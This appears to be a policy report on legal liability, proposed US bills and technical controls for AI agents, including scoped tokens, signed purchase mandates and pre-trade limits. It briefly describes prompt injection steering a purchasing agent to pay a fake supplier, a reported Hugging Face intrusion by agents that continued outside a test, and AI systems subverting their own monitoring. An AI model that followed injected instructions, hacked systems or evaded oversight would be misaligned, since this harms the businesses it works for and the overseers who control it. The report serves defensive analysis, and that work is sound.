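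Negligence law would be less helpful to the invented company after a payment to a false supplier. Many state courts reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, particularly between firms with a contract between them. The company would usually have to rely on the contract instead, much as it would in Europe.

Product liability could apply if a court treats the agent as a product and finds it defective or sold without adequate warnings. According to *Humans are the real AI risk*, a security specialist's commentary in SC Media, US courts have traditionally treated software as a service, but some have begun to let product claims against AI companies go ahead.

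The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a provider advertises that its agent gets approval before every payment, and the agent sometimes pays without it, the FTC can treat the claim as deceptive without proving intent to deceive. The FTC has weaker grounds to act if the provider promised nothing.

Agency law, the rules on when one party's acts bind another, matters for ordinary mistakes. Whether an act is binding depends on what the principal, here the company, allowed or appeared to allow. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* explains how the main doctrines of agency law might apply to AI agents, and the glove order illustrates each one.

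- Actual authority comes from an instruction or a setting, such as the 600-dollar limit. It can also arise by implication. If managers have let the agent reorder gloves for months without stepping in, a court may conclude that they authorised it to do so.
- Apparent authority exists when a seller reasonably believes, because of something the company did, that the agent may place the order. A company that introduces its agent to sellers as its purchasing system will struggle to disown an order for 400 boxes in place of 40.
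- Ratification means accepting an act afterwards. If the company notices the mistake and keeps all 400 boxes because the price was good, it has probably adopted the order as its own.

Courts would have to extend agency doctrine somewhat to cover AI agents, because an agent normally consents to act and software cannot consent. A court also cannot fine an AI agent or make it pay damages, so Mondaq expects courts to ask which person or company authorised the conduct.

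A lawsuit over an AI agent may target its vendor instead of the company that uses it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in California about software that screens job applicants, the court allowed discrimination claims against the software's vendor on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers. The court later gave preliminary approval for older applicants to pursue their claims together. The provider of an AI screening agent could therefore face claims from people it has never dealt with.

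California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants from avoiding a claim by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Mondaq's *When AI Agents Misbehave* correctly describes the "AI did it" defence as foreclosed, but the law does not create a new duty. The injured party still has to prove negligence or some other ground for the claim, and the company can still argue that it took reasonable care.

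Courts apply these rules after harm has happened. Monitoring the purchasing agents may be part of reasonable care, but no rule specifies in advance how much monitoring the company must do.

### Four bills that would add duties

The **Stop Rogue AI Act**, a House bill from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, deals most directly with the daily work of securing agents. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), it would direct NIST to write standards for keeping a continuous inventory of every agent on an organisation's systems, proving who built and operates each one, detecting prompt injection and data theft in real time, and revoking an agent's access at any time.

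Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, adds that NIST would have a year to write the standards, which would also cover tamper-proof logs. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but federal agencies and their contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents. A private company buying gloves would owe no duty under the bill, but might still benefit if its agent provider also sold to the government and offered everyone the same product.

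Security companies including Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox have endorsed the bill. Both could sell products that help customers meet the standards. The bill still addresses a real weakness, because an organisation cannot limit or stop an agent it does not know it has.

Senator Mark Warner's bill, the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), covers agents that consumers use for shopping, travel, banking and similar tasks. It has two competing aims. It would require large online platforms to let users' agents in, and it would require those agents to be trustworthy enough to admit.

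Under the June draft of the AI AGENT Act, an agent's provider would register with the FTC, which could recognise independent bodies to vet agents. The agent would owe its user duties like those of a trustee or a lawyer, which the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) lists in its summary of the draft. An agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm or depart from the user's directions. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, keep real-time records that the user can see, and get specific consent before passing its authority to anyone else. No contract could waive these duties. The FTC could remove repeat offenders from the register and would count each affected user as a separate violation.

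Under the rule on passing authority, an agent that uses a second agent to compare hotels would need the user's express consent to hand over any of its authority. A general clause in its terms would not be enough.

Under the bill, platforms could refuse an agent for security reasons but would have to report the refusal to the FTC, which could review it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine asks how much compulsory access would increase the ways attackers can get into a platform. It also notes that the bill is written for agents that enter through a separate interface and does not address agents that control the user's own browser. Browsers with built-in agents, such as Perplexity's Comet, already work that way.

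The bill does not settle who pays when a registered agent makes a mistake. In Davis Wright Tremaine's example, a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and receives a far more expensive booking than expected. The loss could fall on the consumer, the hotel, the platform or the provider. The June draft deferred the question, directing the FTC to work with other agencies on proposals about harm to businesses and government from agents' fraud, misuse or genuine mistakes.

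**The AI Agent Accountability Act** responds directly to the problem of intent. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced it on 1 October. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations.

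A developer's liability would depend on what it knew about the agent's abilities and what it did about them, so a prosecutor would no longer need to find someone who wanted the break-in. The large developers could hardly claim they had no reason to know about these abilities, because Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed intrusions by their own models.

The test for operators is harder to apply. Software has no state of mind in law, so it is odd to ask whether an agent acted "recklessly". Hawley's account, in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, suggests that the user must have been reckless in deploying the agent. If so, a company whose purchasing agent broke into a supplier's site to find a lower price would have to explain what access it had given the agent and whether anyone was monitoring it. The bill deals only with hacking, so it would not cover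 a payment to a false supplier.

**The AI Kill Switch Act** (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would bind far fewer companies. It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. A company would have to comply if it operates such a system or a product that contains one, offers the technology to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. That would include the largest model providers and perhaps a very successful agent provider that builds on someone else's model, but not a company that only uses agents.

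Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. They would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The Department of Homeland Security could then order proportionate action, such as a suspension. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Penalties would be up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

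The bill's definition of a covered incident includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. It also includes any "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, and sets no minimum harm for these scenarios. Read literally, it would include a purchasing agent that follows injected text and pays a fake supplier. But the bill's examples, such as an AI system that subverts its own monitoring, suggest that the sponsors had something more serious in mind.

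The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, but does not define "other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began in a test and continued outside it, so OpenAI could argue that it did not have to report the attack, and the government could argue that it did. The text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which may be why it does not address incidents that begin in a test and continue outside it. The sponsors introduced the bill ten days later, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), and PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists it as H.R. 9917.

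| Bill | Who it would bind | Main duty | Enforcement | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal agencies and contractors (voluntary for others) | Find, verify, monitor, log and control agents | Conditions on government purchases | Introduced in the House, 9 September 2026 |
| AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) | Providers of consumers' agents, and large online platforms | Care, loyalty, security and records; access for registered agents | FTC register and civil penalties | Before the Senate Commerce Committee |
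| AI Agent Accountability Act | Agents' operators and developers | Reasonable safeguards against hacking (developers); no reckless use (operators) | Prosecution, civil liability and suits by attorneys general | Announced 1 October 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | The largest AI companies | Be able to stop the system, and report incidents within 15 days | Federal orders and daily penalties | In committee, August 2026 |

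Each bill has gaps that another would partly fill, and only the Stop Rogue AI Act covers routine monitoring of a business's agents. The bills look unlikely to pass. Sabin notes that other AI bills have made little progress in Congress this session, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation.

### The case for relying on lawsuits, and what it leaves out

The Trump administration prefers liability to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law works better, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build. He also opposes the liability exemption that, he says, AI companies are asking for.

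Hawley also favours liability, but he thinks it needs a new statute. The two therefore disagree about whether current law can hold someone liable.

A good argument for liability is that it can change behavior faster than regulation. SC Media's commentator writes that regulators cannot produce detailed technical rules fast enough, because the technology has changed by the time a standard is final, whereas executives react quickly when their own company bears the cost of a failure. He proposes a negligence standard that does not demand perfection. A vendor would be liable for foreseeable failures it chose to ignore, and a company would be liable for giving an agent unrestricted write access to its databases with no approval gates or monitoring. Insurers could then price the risk.

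A general duty of care would suit AI agents fairly well because it can adapt to the different precautions that purchasing and screening agents need. The European Union, by contrast, has had to postpone its detailed rules because the standards were not ready.

But the commentary's own comparison with aircraft and cars weakens the case for relying on liability alone. It credits their safety to certification, investigation and liability together, and airlines do not depend on passengers' lawsuits to learn why an aeroplane crashed.

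Existing law may also leave some harms without anyone to sue. According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned in comments to Bloomberg that an agent might do something for which a person would face prosecution, and that current law might hold nobody responsible. Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill aims to address this problem by making developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds important gaps in liability, especially for the companies that develop the models.

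Weil's claim is easiest to accept for criminal law. In a civil case, a victim of the Hugging Face attack could at least argue negligence, and the facts are unusually clear because OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own and investigators published what they found. A smaller case would be much harder to prove. The company that paid a false supplier, for example, would need to show whether the injected text, the agent's design, the model or the company's own settings caused the payment. The evidence is in logs that no law requires anyone to keep for a purchasing agent. If the loss is 3,000 dollars, the company will probably not sue, and neither will the hundreds of others that the same false supplier may have cheated, so liability would give the provider little reason to improve.

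A firm responsible for very large losses may be unable to pay for them. The October panel discussed compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on insurance for nuclear accidents.

Besides relying on courts, the administration has obtained a voluntary accord with the large AI companies, and in October its new Super Intelligence Force told them to report incidents and repair any harm. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes a hearing at which Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the accord's "morally binding" promises as unenforceable.

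### How contracts move the duty

A provider can use its terms of service to pass responsibility to the customer, regardless of what Congress intends. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. The firm observes that the law is moving in the opposite direction from these contract terms.

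Such a clause binds only the two companies that agreed to it. If the purchasing agent damages a seller's website, the seller can still try to sue the provider, because the seller never accepted the provider's terms. The clause would mainly stop the customer from recovering its own losses from the provider. If it came with an indemnity (a promise to cover the other side's costs), the customer might also have to reimburse the provider for what the seller won. The clause could not protect anyone from criminal charges.

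Responsibility can also move down a chain. An agent provider that accepts a clause like this from the model provider has a strong reason to put it in its own terms. The company that bought the agent is last in the chain and cannot pass the risk on unless it has insurance. It chose the agent's permissions, so it should carry part of the risk. But it did not design the model or the product's defences against injected text, and it may not have a full log. A clause that makes it solely responsible gives the most liability to a party that can examine only part of what went wrong.

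Davis Wright Tremaine advises in-house lawyers to require contracts with agent suppliers to cover security, logging, incident notification and liability. The firm does not offer model wording. For the purchasing agent, the four clauses might look like this:

- On security, the provider enforces the company's spending cap and list of approved sellers in software outside the model, and gives notice before it replaces the model.
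- On logging, the company can export every tool call, with its time, its result and the credentials used, and the provider keeps a copy for an agreed period.
- On incident notification, the provider tells the company within a day or so if it learns of an attack on the product, including one that affected only other customers.
- On liability, the provider pays for losses caused by its own failures, such as a payment above the cap, and the company pays for losses caused by permissions it chose.

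The last clause, which divides liability, depends on the logging clause, because without records neither side can show whose failure caused the loss. A buyer that can win only one concession should probably ask for the logging clause.

A small company may win no concessions, because large providers often sell on standard terms. The SC Media commentator wants the law to address this, and argues that neither vendors nor deployers should be able to use contract terms to override a basic duty of care. The AI AGENT Act would do something similar for consumers, but it would probably not benefit a business that buys an agent to do its own purchasing. A company that cannot change the terms can still limit its possible loss by giving the agent less money and fewer permissions.

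### Official guidance, and the duties that recur

Government guidance on agents is voluntary, but it can matter in court. A judge or jury deciding what precautions were reasonable may look at what official bodies recommended at the time, so a company that ignored well-known advice would be in a weaker position than one that followed it.

NIST has not finished a security standard for agents. NIST AI 800-5 records points on which informed commenters agreed, but it does not set requirements. In December 2025 NIST released a draft profile that applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. According to Mondaq, the draft's three concerns are securing AI systems, using AI for defence and countering attacks that use AI. Securing AI systems is the concern most directly relevant to agents, though much of the rest of the draft is about AI in general.

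*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate issued with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and other partner agencies, is more specific. It recommends that organisations begin with low-risk tasks and give an agent no more access than it needs. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, gives similar advice in four parts: limiting risks before deployment, making people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users to act responsibly. It says organisations should decide which actions need a person's approval, and it warns that people who approve many requests may come to trust the system too readily.

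Much of this advice overlaps with the bills and with what Davis Wright Tremaine tells its clients. An organisation should know which agents it has and what credentials they hold, limit each one to the access its task requires, keep records of what it does, and be able to cut it off. The Stop Rogue AI Act has all four requirements. The AI AGENT Act has versions of them for consumers: a register, limits on passing authority, records and a right to revoke access. The Kill Switch Act concentrates on cutting agents off, and the Hawley-Murphy bill leaves courts to define "reasonable safeguards". If that bill passed, a court might well use the other lists to decide what was reasonable.

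These measures cost little compared with the harm they could prevent, and a company can start on the inventory and permissions without waiting for Congress or a provider. Monitoring is harder to specify. At the Senate hearing that Krishnan covers, METR's president, Chris Painter, said that the speed and volume of agents' activity often make detailed human supervision impossible, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards for monitoring agents in real time. Until NIST writes them, a company has no official figure for how many harmful actions its monitor should catch or how quickly someone must respond.

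## Giving an agent an identity and limited authority that other companies can check

An order from the purchasing agent reaches a seller, a payment network and perhaps a second agent, none of which can see who in the company asked for it. Each needs to know which agent is acting, for whom, and with what permission. Otherwise a seller cannot tell a genuine order from a thief's, and the company may not be able to show later which of its agents spent the money.

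### Why lending the agent a login fails

Suppose the site manager gives the agent her username and password for a supplier's website. The supplier's records will show every order as hers, even if the agent or someone who stole the password placed it. The password also opens her whole account, so an agent that only needs to buy safety goggles can read old invoices and change the delivery address. The password keeps working after the agent has finished. If something goes wrong, the company has to change it, which locks out the manager and every other tool that uses it.

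Giving the agent its own account solves part of this. The supplier can see that an agent placed the order, and the company can close that account without affecting anyone else. But if forty managers share the agent, the account needs enough permissions for all forty, and the supplier's record no longer shows which of them asked for the goggles. The record has to identify both the person and the agent.

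None of this is unique to AI. In a post based on public comments about agent identity, NIST says many of the weak practices it covers have troubled identity systems for decades.

### A token for one purchase of up to 500 dollars

The usual alternative to a shared password is a token, a piece of data that lets its holder do certain things for a certain time. Many websites already issue tokens through a standard called OAuth. For example, a user can connect a calendar app to an email account without giving the app the password. The user approves the connection with the email company, which then gives the app a token.

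An agent's token should state the user, the agent, the permitted action and the expiry time. If a manager asks an agent to order goggles, for example, the permitted action might be buying goggles for no more than 500 dollars in total. The issuer signs the token cryptographically so anyone who receives it can detect a change.

1. The manager signs in and approves the request. The company's authorisation server, the software that issues its tokens, checks that she may spend this much and gives the purchasing agent a first token.
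2. The purchasing agent wants help from a price-comparison agent that another firm runs. It keeps its own token and asks the server for a weaker one to hand over.
3. The comparison agent reports its prices, and the purchasing agent chooses a basket that costs 460 dollars. The server issues a token for that payment only.
4. The seller checks the signature, the amount and the expiry time, and accepts the order. The server records that the agent has used the payment token, so it will not work twice.

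| | First token | Comparison token | Payment token |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Site manager | Site manager | Site manager |
| Agent | Purchasing agent | Comparison agent, on behalf of the purchasing agent | Purchasing agent |
| Permitted action | Buy safety goggles for up to $500 in total | Read goggle prices from three sellers | Pay one seller $460 for one basket, once |
| Expires after | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |

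A hand-over can remove permissions but never add any. An attacker who takes control of the comparison agent can still make it report false prices, but cannot make it buy anything.

The spending cap needs more care than the other fields. If the server only checked each payment token against the 500-dollar limit, the agent could get one token for 460 dollars and another for 450, and spend 910 dollars with two valid tokens. The server has to keep a running total and refuse any token that would take it above 500 dollars.

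Revoking a token may not take effect right away. A seller that checks only the token's signature gets an immediate answer but cannot tell whether the company has cancelled the token. If the seller instead asks the company's server about every token, cancellation takes effect at once, but the server must always be available and every use is visible to it. Short expiry times are a compromise, because a cancelled payment token then works for at most two more minutes. The company can also cancel the first token, which stops the server from issuing more payment tokens from it.

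Most tokens work for anyone who holds them. In a stricter design, the agent also has to sign each request with a secret key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. A thief who takes over the machine that stores both the token and the key could still use them.

### How a trusted service can misuse its authority for someone else

The company's finance agent may read invoices from every site, but each site manager may read only her own site's invoices. Suppose the manager's purchasing agent asks the finance agent for all the company's recent goggle invoices. The finance agent checks its own permissions, finds that it may read all the invoices, and sends them. The manager now has confidential prices from other sites, even though nobody stole a credential.

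Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Someone who lacks the authority to do something gets a service that has it, the "deputy", to do it for them. To prevent this, the purchasing agent sends a token that identifies the manager, and the finance agent does only what both the manager and the purchasing agent have permission to do.

Prompt injection turns an agent into a confused deputy too, but this remedy does little against it. If the purchasing agent follows hidden instructions on a seller's page to send over the company's order history, it acts under the manager's own authority, and she may well have permission to read that history. The narrow token works better because it covers only buying goggles. But it will not stop the agent from following injected instructions to spend 460 dollars on goggles at a fraudulent shop, because the manager approved that kind of purchase.

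### The theft of Drift's tokens

The 2025 theft from Salesloft, the maker of the AI chat tool Drift, shows how much damage broad, long-lasting tokens can do. Customers had connected Drift to their accounts at Salesforce and elsewhere, so one supplier held the tokens for all those accounts. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott, reports that intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025. They used stolen tokens to take data from Salesforce customers from 8 August until at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

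The thieves copied support cases and account records in search of more credentials, including keys to other cloud services, according to ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025). They also deleted their search jobs to make detection harder.

Salesloft announced on 20 August that it had detected a security issue in Drift, twelve days after the first known theft of data. It asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel their old tokens, but Krebs on Security (2025) points out that the notice did not mention that the tokens had been stolen. Google's threat researchers made the theft public on 26 August, so for six days a customer could have followed Salesloft's advice without knowing to check for stolen data as well.

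Several parties could cut off Drift's access, but this didn't help until someone noticed the theft. Salesforce and Salesloft revoked Drift's tokens and removed the app from Salesforce's marketplace, according to the security company Wiz. Google did the same for its own services, because the thieves had also opened a small number of mailboxes through a Drift email connection. Customers could also disconnect Drift themselves.

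Wiz advised customers to replace the credentials for every app connected to Drift, including those unrelated to Salesforce. A customer could do that only if it knew which apps it had connected, which is one reason for the agent inventory in the proposed Stop Rogue AI Act.

Short-lived access tokens would not have been enough to prevent the theft, because the thieves also took refresh tokens, which an application exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again. A thief with a refresh token can keep renewing access even if each access token lasts only five minutes. Refresh tokens therefore also need firm expiry dates, or a link to a secret key that the thief does not have.

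Google found no weakness in Salesforce's platform, which accepted valid tokens. The tokens showed that customers had given Drift access, but not that Drift was using it. An agent's identity has the same problem if anyone who copies its token can act in its name.

### NIST's proposed demonstration

The most developed official work on this problem in the United States is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project for the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercially available products. The project would test identity and permission controls for agents inside organisations and, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, produce a practical guide.

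Besides logging in, the concept paper has sections on authorisation, on prompt injection, and on auditing and "non-repudiation", which means keeping records that a party cannot later plausibly deny. Project Navi, a company with its own proposed design, addresses these sections in its response. Another response, *Re* by astral100, lists the existing standards at the centre of the paper. OAuth 2.0 handles permissions, OpenID Connect lets one service confirm to another who has signed in, and SPIFFE gives each running program an identity that other programs can verify.

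The same respondent asked NIST to add identity systems for agents on open networks, which would fill an important gap. Systems inside one company can all trust the same authorisation server, but a seller that has never heard of the company has no obvious reason to trust a token from that server, even if the token grants very limited authority.

Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that NIST received more than 600 formal responses. NIST has since released a summary of them and now accepts feedback continuously, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper sets no requirements, so a vendor cannot meaningfully claim to comply with it, but companies can already use the standards it discusses.

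### What a signed purchase mandate proves

Payment companies have designed ways for a buyer's agent to prove its authority to a seller it has never dealt with. Google announced one of these, AP2, in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*.

AP2 records a user's approval in mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and how much it may pay. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods, and a Payment Mandate covers the payment. Either can be open, setting conditions before anyone has chosen a basket, or closed, covering a specific purchase. For the manager's order, the open mandates would specify safety goggles and the 500-dollar limit, and the closed ones the 460-dollar basket.

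The user approves the conditions through a trusted surface, AP2's term for a screen that the other parties rely on to obtain informed consent. This keeps the agent from writing its own permission. The seller then checks that the agent is approved to buy these particular items.

The protocol's documentation lists three problems that agents create for existing payment systems, and mandates solve them to different degrees.

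- **Authorisation** is whether the user gave the agent authority for this purchase. A valid mandate is strong evidence that someone with control of the user's signing key approved the conditions, though that person could be a thief with an unlocked phone.
- **Authenticity** is whether the agent's request reflects what the user really wanted. A mandate can show that a basket meets the written conditions. It cannot show that the goggles fit over a worker's glasses, or that injected text had no influence on the agent's choice.
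- **Accountability** is who answers for a fraudulent or mistaken purchase. Signed mandates give investigators a record of what each party approved, but the parties still need contracts or law to decide who bears the loss.

A fraudulent seller can also sign a description of goggles it never intends to ship. AP2 does not move the money either. Eco explains that a card network or bank still has to decide whether the payment is valid.

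Visa's approval of an agent under its Trusted Agent Protocol does not prove that a particular user wanted to buy particular items, so a seller could reasonably ask for a mandate as well.

### Whether a shopping agent must identify itself

Perplexity decided not to tell Amazon when its agent was shopping there, and Amazon sued. The case led to the first ruling by a US federal appeals court on whether agents may use online platforms for their users, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

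Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer. When a user asks its assistant to find something on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Browsers usually describe themselves to websites in a short text called a user-agent string. Perplexity could have used this string to identify the assistant, but Amazon could then have blocked the assistant.

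Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the store. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon also says that the companies agreed to pause agentic shopping in 2024, and that Perplexity later resumed it with an agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and a similar California law. A judge called the question close but temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon in March 2026.

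On appeal, Amazon argued that Perplexity itself was entering its store, because Perplexity's servers directed the assistant. It quoted Perplexity's claim that the assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper". It also relied on an earlier case in which Facebook won against a company that kept sending messages through users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop.

Perplexity replied that the user's browser, not Perplexity's own computers, contacted Amazon's, much as Apple's Safari does when it fills in a shopper's address at checkout. Perplexity also argued that software has no intention apart from its user's. At the hearing, one of the judges, Eric Tung, suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", as Stockopedia reports, and said that much of the case depended on the right analogy.

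The appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. Smith (2026) wrote for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the hacking law punishes people who gain access, and that the assistant is a tool. On the evidence so far, it was the user who accessed Amazon. The judge added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity, which Congress probably did not want.

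The court also found Amazon's evidence of security risks weak. Only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon. In September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The court did not rule on whether an agent must identify itself. Rijo (2026) writes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that retailers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar", which goes further than the court did. The decision concerned two statutes and one product. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, or could be liable if it had more control over the assistant. It also left Amazon free to restrict access through its terms of service.

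Amazon has since relied more on those terms. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to store customers' credentials (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent could use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

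The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, accusing it of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This could matter because the August ruling relied on the finding that Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. If Amazon proves that they did in some version of the product, the court's reasoning may not protect that version. On 1 December, a judge dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to Eslinger (2026), *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*.

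A company that uses purchasing agents should therefore read the terms of the shops it buys from. Even if an undisclosed agent breaks no hacking law, the shop may be able to close the company's account.

### Traceability, privacy and the power to exclude rivals

Amazon has a reasonable argument that shopping agents should identify themselves. Its spokesperson compared them to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. If a shop can tell an agent from its user, it can also block the agent after an attack without locking out the customer.

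But Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep other companies' agents out. It is developing its own shopping tools, including Buy For Me and Rufus, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Its advertising business, which PPC Land puts at 68.6 billion dollars, depends on people seeing adverts as they shop. Perplexity says Amazon objects because agents "don't have eyeballs". The two motives are hard to separate from outside, because the user-agent string that would make Perplexity's agent accountable would also make it easy to block.

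Requiring agents to identify themselves would be fairer if it came with some limit on platforms' right to refuse them, as in the proposed AI AGENT Act. Without such a limit, agents that identify themselves are the easiest to block, which gives their makers a reason to hide them.

Identification can also reveal too much about the user. If an agent shows every shop the same identifier, the shops can combine their records and reconstruct what one person buys. An agent could instead use a different identifier with each shop, so that a shop recognises a returning agent but cannot match it to purchases elsewhere. The agent provider would record which identifiers belong to the same agent and disclose this in a dispute. But two shops attacked by the same agent could not discover this by comparing their records.

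The provider would also hold a lot of information about its users. In November 2026, two Comet users sued Perplexity, alleging that it kept collecting the addresses of websites they visited after they had turned that tracking off, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*. The allegation is unproven, but it shows why users might hesitate to let one company keep the record of everything their agents do.

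The company can keep much of this information from the seller. To accept the order for goggles, the seller needs a delivery address and proof that a recognised agent may pay 460 dollars for that basket. It does not need the first token, which includes the 500-dollar limit, and if it knew that limit it might raise its price to 499 dollars.

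## Setting limits that software enforces before an action takes effect

A token for one purchase of up to 500 dollars is a small hard limit. The company also needs limits on all its agents together, because hundreds of purchases that are each within their token's limit can add up to a sum nobody intended. Stock markets have required limits of this kind for more than a decade because trading software also acts faster than people can read. In the best-documented failure, a broker had a limit but had not connected it to the software that sent its orders.

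### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software made trades that no customer had ordered, and Knight lost more than 460 million dollars. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

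Knight's order router, which ran on eight servers, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of the servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and never retested the function. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

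When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server with that setting on. The server kept sending small orders for each one because it no longer counted the shares it had already traded. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

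Knight had a chance to prevent this. Between about 8:01 that morning and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 automated e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff did not usually read them, and nobody acted on them.

The unwanted trades piled up in an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could block an order. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. While looking for the cause, engineers removed the new code from the seven good servers, and this activated Power Peg there too.

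Checking each order separately would probably not have been enough, since each small order could look normal. The SEC noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders that left the router with those that had entered it.

### What brokers must check before an order goes out

Knight broke a rule already in force, Rule 15c3-5 (the market access rule), which the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) had created almost two years earlier. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), a proposal for controlling trading agents, describes the rule as a response to Knight and gives the loss as 440 million dollars, but the SEC's documents contradict both points.

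The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* binds firms with "market access", which it defines mainly as the ability to trade on an exchange as a member, or on a similar venue as a subscriber. Other investors have to trade through such a firm, so it can check every order. Its controls must block orders that would take a customer or the firm itself over a pre-set credit or capital limit, orders with abnormal prices or sizes, and orders that look like duplicates. The firm must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them each year.

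According to the National Law Review, SEC staff said in 2014 that a broker may give a client control of specific regulatory checks only if the client is itself a broker-dealer, is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account.

Knight paid 12 million dollars to settle the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. Knight had reviewed its controls beforehand and concluded that they complied. It listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

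The EU's equivalent is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which sets more specific duties for firms that trade by algorithm:

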